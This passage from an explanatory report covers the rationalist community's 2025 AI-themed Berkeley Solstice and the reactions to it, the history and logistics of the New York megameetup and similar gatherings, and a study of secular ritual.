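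Arnold took precautions. He held three rehearsals and tried to invite people he expected to dislike the central arc. Half an hour before the start, he was still rewriting a speech with someone the dress rehearsal had alienated. He encouraged the audience to step out or tune out during the dark part, and afterwards he offered a refund to anyone who had left feeling worse. He also planned a quiet place to talk around a firepit at the afterparty, but when he got there, all the firepits were taken and the area was too loud for announcements. Several people who looked for the conversation never found it.

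The order of the programme caused a bigger problem. Some people left halfway through because the evening seemed too despairing, so they sat through the darkness but missed the parts meant to help. Arnold thought his biggest mistake was not telling people, as the darkness began, that it might be intense and that he had worked hard to leave them better off.

One attendee stayed to the end of the 2025 ceremony and still left "angry and sad". This person had left the 2024 ceremony feeling defiant and had prepared for a darker one in 2025. The middle hour brought up grief and anger that the attendee thought were already dealt with, and the hopeful ending felt more intellectual than emotional, and weaker than what came before. The attendee called the evening "Depression as a service" but was glad that Arnold had tried it.

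It worked for others. Amanda Luce had worried that a Solstice about AI would exclude newcomers, but as she walked to the afterparty she felt the service had been for people like her. In *Little Echo*, the blogger Zvi (2025) agrees with Arnold about the odds and cried while writing about the evening, but kept hearing a defiant refrain: "I believe that we will win." A first-time viewer who replied to *Livestream for Bay Secular Solstice* called it beautiful.

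Arnold sent out a feedback form and particularly asked for replies from people who had felt alienated, had left early or had chosen not to come. He later told RNS that a small minority had felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while plenty of others found the evening moving or even "healing". His summary gives no figures for the size of the minority or the number of replies. People who walked out may also have been less willing to fill in the form.

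### Whether it recruits people to a view

Arnold wanted to let people grieve in advance, a little like a Stoic meditation on death, so that a vague fear would have less power over them. He said he wasn't asking anyone to become more pessimistic. He expected fewer than a quarter of attendees to share his pessimism, and thought another substantial group didn't know how to think about the question.

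The estimate is a guess, but it shows that he didn't take the audience's agreement for granted. If he was right, the risk of persuasion was also more serious, because many undecided people were sitting in the dark while the founder of their holiday told them, close to tears, that he didn't expect humanity to survive. Arnold acknowledged this risk and wrote that organisers shouldn't use a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people believe, but a speech can do that even if the speaker doesn't intend it.

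Heninger, the Christian critic of the 2023 ceremony, had already raised a version of this objection. He argued that putting an idea in the programme marks it as acceptable in the community, even if nobody tells the audience to believe it. His example was "Great Transhumanist Future", a song in which a coder takes the sun apart within twenty years using "some big old computer". Heninger heard this as a call to speed up AI development, which some of the organisers think would kill everyone. He also pointed out that "Brighter Than Today" disparages people who warn that a new technology is dangerous.

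Tchetchetkine strongly disagreed about the first song. She said that she didn't want to advocate any such thing, that she was fairly sure its author didn't either, and that a fictional character can hold views the author doesn't. She had considered changing a "will" to a "may" to make the vision less certain, but the song's author preferred the original.

That defence is reasonable for a song but weaker for the "Last Solstice" speech, because Arnold was speaking for himself. Tchetchetkine, who has helped to produce the ceremony since 2015 and co-directs its choir, said after the 2025 event that she was "not as doomy" as Arnold, although she found his fear plausible. Her response is slight evidence that people can resist the ceremony's influence, but she is an experienced organiser, and newcomers may respond differently. It would help to ask attendees for their estimates before and after a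 ceremony.

### Whether the community rewards sadness

Someone who decided not to attend in 2025 told Arnold that rationalist culture seemed fixated on pessimism. To them, it seemed unhealthy for the community's biggest holiday to encourage this and to let people gain status by being sad in front of everyone, in a sort of contest to make the audience cry.

Arnold thought this was a real concern. He replied that the community's pessimism is about right as a prediction and lets it react early to bad things, but that something could still be wrong with the culture. For example, he thinks rationalists were right to lock down early for Covid, but a year later many were stuck in group arrangements that were probably too cautious. He was still thinking about the question.

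His defence of the predictions doesn't answer the complaint about status, because a community can be right about a danger and still give too much admiration to people who weep about it. Arnold had noticed something similar three years earlier. In *The Meditation on Winter*, he recalled writing a new speech from his own grief for each of his first several ceremonies. He later decided it was "pretty obnoxious" for a holiday to rely on an organiser who had suffered that year and could make a good speech out of it. The centrepiece in 2025 was again a speech about Arnold's own fear.

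### A theme for one year

Some people dread a yearly evening about extinction, and Arnold doesn't want one either. He said such an evening needed to happen once, but told RNS that making AI pessimism the point of every Solstice wouldn't be healthy. He would like each organiser to speak strongly to part of the audience while making the evening worthwhile for everyone else. He admitted that this risks people's trust in the institution.

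It is too early to know whether Berkeley will do as he hopes. *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* was announced as a celebration of warmth, light and community, but summer ceremonies are usually light-hearted. Berkeley wasn't among the first entries in Screwtape's list of ceremonies for the coming winter, and by early December 2026 no programme for a Berkeley ceremony was readily available. Screwtape's description of a typical Solstice, written for organisers everywhere, has a night section about disease, hunger and cold, followed by "worse dangers" that come from science or from an uncaring universe, but it doesn't mention AI by name.

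## Megameetups and what the gatherings do for local groups

A megameetup brings members of several local groups together, usually for a weekend and with somewhere to sleep. A local meetup might be ten people in a bar on a Wednesday evening, whereas a megameetup might be a hundred people, many of whom have travelled for hours and stay up most of the night talking. Megameetups differ from conferences mainly in that most are unconferences, where the attendees propose and run the sessions. The Solstice is a separate, scripted event, and in New York people can attend either one without the other.

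The New York gathering is the East Coast Rationalist Megameetup. Skyler Crossman, the meetups czar, has been its lead organiser since 2019 and posts on LessWrong as Screwtape. Most of the evidence about the event comes from him, and he is hardly neutral, since he met the community there and wants the event to grow.

### From shared couches to a hostel

Crossman's 2024 essay *On The Rationalist Megameetup* traces the event to 2011, several months before the first Solstice. Someone asked LessWrong groups in nearby cities to carpool to New York, sleep on local members' couches and spend a weekend teaching each other skills. It went well enough to repeat the next year. In the plan for that second weekend, the organiser called it "Primarily a social event, with some skill transfer" and listed helping lone rationalists join the community as one of its aims.

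Crossman learned about these early weekends only while researching the essay. The 2018 organisers called theirs the second annual megameetup, so the event's age, like the Solstice's, depends on what you count.

The Solstice gave people a better reason to travel. After the 2013 ceremony, visitors wanted to keep talking for longer than they could stay in the theatre. In 2014 the megameetup took place on the same weekend as the Solstice, mostly in a New York group house called Highgarden. The house wasn't available in 2016, so people met in a mall, which was much less satisfying. The next year an organiser named Taymon rented a nine-bedroom place, where about 36 people slept on the Saturday night, some on air mattresses. The organisers skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, and Crossman went back to a rented apartment in 2022.

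Attendees often complained in the post-event survey that the megameetup was too crowded, and said they would pay more for space. *2023 East Coast Rationalist Megameetup* (2023) gave another reason to move: New York was getting stricter about large Airbnb rentals. Crossman moved the event to a Holiday Inn in Brooklyn, which it also filled. Writing as Skyler, he reported in *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice* (2024) that the megameetup had filled every space it had used since 2019. The 2024 venue, a Sheraton, was big enough to hold the Solstice as well.

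In 2025 both events moved to a hostel in Manhattan, where the 2026 ceremony is also due to take place. Around a hundred people come to the megameetup.

### Why the venue is hard to find

The megameetup has to be on the Solstice weekend and near a subway line. People have already paid to travel to the ceremony, so Crossman thinks that if he moved the megameetup to another time or place, somebody would start a new one in New York that weekend. One year the venue was in New Jersey, served by a bus but not the subway, and the afterparty split in two because some people didn't want to take the bus.

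A megameetup also needs beds, preferably in the same building as the event. If people sleep elsewhere, they go back and forth at odd hours and invite each other to their rooms, so the bedrooms become part of the venue anyway. Every year, someone discovers around three in the morning that they have nowhere to stay. The building must also be large, because everyone at the Solstice may come to the afterparty and stay very late.

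A megameetup also has to be cheap enough for a student with no money. When Crossman first went to a Solstice, he had recently left college and was broke. He stayed in a hostel that wasn't near anything, ate canned fruit and granola bars, and made no friends. The second time, he slept at the megameetup, which cost less than the hostel, and made many friends.

New York has buildings that can sleep more than a hundred people, but they aren't cheap. Crossman summarizes the tradeoff as "Overnight, large, NYC, or cheap, pick three." In 2024 he expected to give up on cheap first, and hoped that charging some people more than others would keep the event open to students and newcomers. *Solstice Season 2025* offered hostel rooms with eight bunk beds, which looks like an attempt to keep all four.

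Crossman could instead limit the numbers by taking applications, or spread people over several apartments. He thinks applications would mean more work and separate apartments less mixing. One reader of his essay suggested a ticket price that depends on how many places are left and how soon the event is, which might fill the space almost exactly but would make it harder to plan a budget. Crossman hopes for something much larger than a hundred people in a hostel, like DEF CON or Dragon Con, a hacker convention and a science-fiction convention that bring tens of thousands of people to a city.

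### The other large gatherings

Other regions copied the format in 2013 and 2014. Seattle and Vancouver held a megameetup, followed by Upper Canada, Australia and Europe, and Boston also held one. Crossman suspects that the words "East Coast" encouraged this by implying that other coasts could have one too, though he calls this wild conjecture. Most of these events stopped. Only New York's and Europe's became large annual gatherings, and newer events have since developed around Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue run by the team behind LessWrong.

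| Gathering | Dates | Place | Usual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast Rationalist Megameetup | 19–22 December 2025 | Hostel, New York | Event and bed sold separately |
| West Coast Megameetup | 5–6 December 2025 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | $50 |
| LessOnline | 5–7 June 2026 | Lighthaven, Berkeley | $550, then $675 from April |
| Bay Summer Solstice | 20 June 2026 | Shoreline park, Richmond, California | $25 suggested |
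| LessWrong Community Weekend | 11–14 September 2026 | Youth hostel, Berlin | €225–275 with bed and meals |

The LessWrong Community Weekend in Berlin is the gathering most like New York's, and more than twice the size. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026 applications are open* (2026) forecast that the thirteenth one would draw more than 250 people, who would take over the whole hostel and fill a shared schedule with over 100 sessions. The Berlin weekend is easier to plan than New York's because it doesn't have to fit around a ceremony in December. Its organisers also choose from applicants, and they help those who can't afford the regular ticket with money from people who volunteer to pay €300 or more. Crossman went in 2023, found it very familiar and took a lot of notes for New York.

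LessOnline is a festival for bloggers and their readers, and *LessOnline ticket sales are live* (2026) announced its third year. It is a more professional event, and Crossman was pretty sure that running the first one was a full-time job for at least two people for months. He also calculated that tickets with a bed for both the Berlin and New York events in 2023 would together have cost less than admission alone to LessOnline.

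The West Coast Megameetup is held around the Berkeley Solstice, just as New York's is held around the New York Solstice, with an unconference beforehand and an afterparty. In 2025, Lighthaven also stayed open for the rest of December, so visitors could rent a room and work or socialise there.

The Bay Summer Solstice lasts a single day, with capture the flag, picnics and singing. Secular Solstice describes an early one on the cliffs of the Marin Headlands, north of San Francisco, which drew about 100 people. They drummed as the sun went down and, without planning to, fell silent the moment it disappeared. In the feedback survey, 26 of the 28 people who rated the day called it good or better.

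### What local groups might gain

Crossman argues for big events because "without an influx of new people any community slowly dies of attrition", and because new people often first appear at them.

Most of the regional megameetups stopped after the mid-2010s, yet Crossman says that all the places that held them still have thriving rationalist communities. A region can evidently do without its own megameetup, although some of its members may travel to New York or Berlin instead. It is more plausible that the gatherings help local groups than that they are essential.

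These gatherings could help local groups by giving people an easy first meeting. Crossman points out that many people who wouldn't drive three hours for an evening with nine strangers would do it to meet a hundred people over a weekend, and that some of them later make the same drive to see nine friends. In *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026* (2026), the Berlin organisers urge people who have never been to a meetup to apply, and assure them that they won't be the only one. This all seems likely to help, but the organisers don't give the share of newcomers at either event, or the share who go on to join a local group. The New York organisers already survey their attendees, so they could easily find out by adding a question about this and repeating it a year later.

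The closest evidence of what these gatherings do for local groups comes from a different sort of event. Scott Alexander once spent an autumn touring American meetups of his readers while advertising others around the world on his blog. His coordinator then surveyed the organisers, and 81 confirmed that their meetup had happened. Nearly 1,500 people had come. Attendance was about 2.3 times the usual level overall, and 1.6 times in the cities Alexander didn't visit. At the 40 meetups with usable figures, new mailing-list sign-ups averaged 77% of the group's usual attendance. Alexander said this seemed implausibly large, and he didn't know how many of those people would come back.

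Based on these figures, advertising seems to bring in newcomers even without a famous guest. The megameetup also seems less essential as a source of new members, because the advertised rounds now reach more than 180 cities and attendees don't have to book accommodation.

A megameetup has the advantage of mixing people from distant groups. Montreal, Boston, Washington and New York are too far apart for casual visits, but at the megameetup Crossman hears about the odd new holiday that Baltimore has tried, or how the group house in Montreal is getting on. Some local organisers, including DC ACX and Rationality Meetups, encourage their members to go. The friendships can last. Crossman spent most of his first megameetup with people from Boston, kept visiting them, and moved there in 2019. In December 2025 he was still talking to two of them.

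He is also the best evidence that the event produces organisers. Within a few years he went from attending the megameetup to running it, and he now coordinates meetups around the world. He is only one example, and people who went once and never organised anything are unlikely to write essays about it. But a volunteer network depends heavily on the few people willing to do the work, so even one such recruit in a decade could matter a lot.

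There is much less evidence that people learn to reason better. Crossman says he would feel he was failing if everybody made friends but learned nothing about making decisions, though he admits there is usually less practice than he'd like. He leaves rationality games out on tables, someone usually gives a short talk on Bayes' rule, and one year an attendee ran a set of workshops. In 2025 he tried an opening speech in which he told people three times to introduce themselves to a stranger. The third time, they also had to ask the stranger for the formula for Bayes' rule, which he had just given the audience. This is a good icebreaker, but recalling a formula a minute later doesn't show that someone can use it on a real decision, and none of these activities included a test of whether anyone's decisions improved.

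The Solstice also helps small groups without requiring anyone to travel. Organisers share their songs, speeches and programmes online, and a group of twelve can use them in a living room. The New Zealand organiser who held a midwinter dinner thanked Arnold for resources that had helped bring the holiday to a community there. This benefit is real and easy to trace, but it gives a group only one good evening, and the group still needs a reason to meet afterwards.

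### An outside study of secular ritual

Researchers outside the community have studied a similar ceremony, the meetings of Sunday Assembly, a secular movement that helped put on two of the 2014 Solstices. These meetings copy the format of an evangelical church service, with pop songs instead of hymns and a talk instead of a sermon. In *United on Sunday*, Charles, van Mulukom and colleagues (2021) measured whether people felt closer to each other after a meeting.

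The researchers recruited 49 people at four Sunday Assemblies in England and compared them with 50 people from four churches, chosen to match in congregation size and education. Everyone filled in a questionnaire before and after the service. Six questions were about people's feelings toward the group, such as how connected they felt to it and how much they trusted and liked the others. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

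At the Sunday Assemblies, the average score rose from 4.27 to 4.96, or roughly from "moderately" to "quite a bit". A rise that large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). Scores rose at the churches too. The difference between the two rises narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052, against the usual cutoff of 0.05), so the study doesn't establish that the two kinds of service work equally well. The churchgoers felt closer to each other before and after the service, and were about 18 years older on average.

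Charles and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't register their analysis in advance and that they studied only one kind of secular ritual. The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time together without a ritual, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in the Solstice. An hour of coffee and conversation might have had the same effect.

The result still makes it more believable that people leave a Solstice feeling closer to the rest of the audience, since Sunday Assembly and Solstice both involve a crowd singing together and listening to talks. But at Sunday Assembly, closeness rose most among the people whose positive feelings rose most, and a Solstice deliberately makes people sad for part of the evening. If the same link holds at a Solstice, people who cheer up again by the end should feel closer to the audience, while those who left the 2025 Berkeley ceremony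 angry or in despair may not have felt much closer.

The study also measured closeness within minutes of the service, so it can't show whether the feeling lasts a week, let alone a year. Participants felt closer to the people in the room, but at a megameetup those people soon go home to different cities. A small ceremony among people who will see each other the following week might well do more to keep a local group going.

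### Volunteers, money and the afterparty

In *Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing*, written at one in the morning just after he ran the 2025 megameetup, Screwtape estimated that he had slept about twelve hours in the last seventy-two. He had spent the weekend worrying that his guests would burn down the hostel or fly to Berkeley for a Solstice that had already happened. He does enjoy some of the work, such as the speech he gives each year to thank the helpers, after which somebody thanks him and over a hundred people applaud.

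The New York event changed organizers in 2018 and again in 2019, and Crossman has run it since. He also helps with the New York Solstice, coordinates the advertised local meetups and works on events at Lighthaven. These projects benefit from having one capable person do so much, but if he burned out, several of them would need a replacement at once.

Most of the gatherings rely on unpaid work and charge modest prices. The Berlin weekend makes no money for anyone, and its organisers have no marketing budget, so they rely on word of mouth. *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* asked attendees to sign up for a volunteer shift and suggested a donation to cover the park, insurance, food and supplies. Some money also reaches local groups. Crossman, whose role depends on grants, will sometimes pay for a meetup's pizza if the organiser sends him photographs of happy rationalists. LessOnline benefits from paid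 staff, but its price would put off many students.

The organisers have to find room at the afterparty for people who come from the Solstice and have no other connection to the megameetup. Crossman doesn't want to turn them away, because gatecrashers are hard to spot at a big event and he worries about creating an "asshole filter", a rule that keeps out only the people considerate enough to obey it.

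### The pull of Berkeley

A good gathering can also take people away from their local group. In *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, written a few days before the 2025 megameetup, Crossman describes a man, a composite of several real people, who goes to LessOnline, has the best weekend of his life and moves to Berkeley. He then finds that half of his new friends live in places like Austin, Seattle or New York. The rent is high, he has to work, and nobody brings him lunch. Others who move never become as much a part of the community as they had hoped, and some leave with hard feelings.

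Crossman advises asking where the people you talked to live, because the people matter more than the venue. He grants that Berkeley has more LessWrong-style rationalists than anywhere else, and that moving there is right for some people. Arnold, who lives there, endorsed the post and warned that Berkeley is unusually professionalised, and that its many competing activities sometimes make it harder to find a community.

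One person who had moved to Berkeley from New York disagreed in part. They were thriving there as they hadn't in any other city, because they wanted to spend nearly all their time outside work with rationalist friends. They thought that someone content with a weekly meetup and a couple of festivals a year had plenty of other options.

Moving is a question of the person's own happiness, but the group they leave loses a member, and probably a keen one, since people who rarely come to meetups have little reason to move across the country for more of them. How often this happens is unknown. Berkeley isn't the only place that gains members this way; Crossman, for example, moved to Boston. A commenter who lives in Virginia, just outside Washington, had tried to start regular casual events in the city but more often drove to Maryland, where there are clusters of rationalists in Rockville and Baltimore.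 In Boston, by contrast, an organiser trying to schedule a board game night found that Tuesday was the only evening that week without an event.
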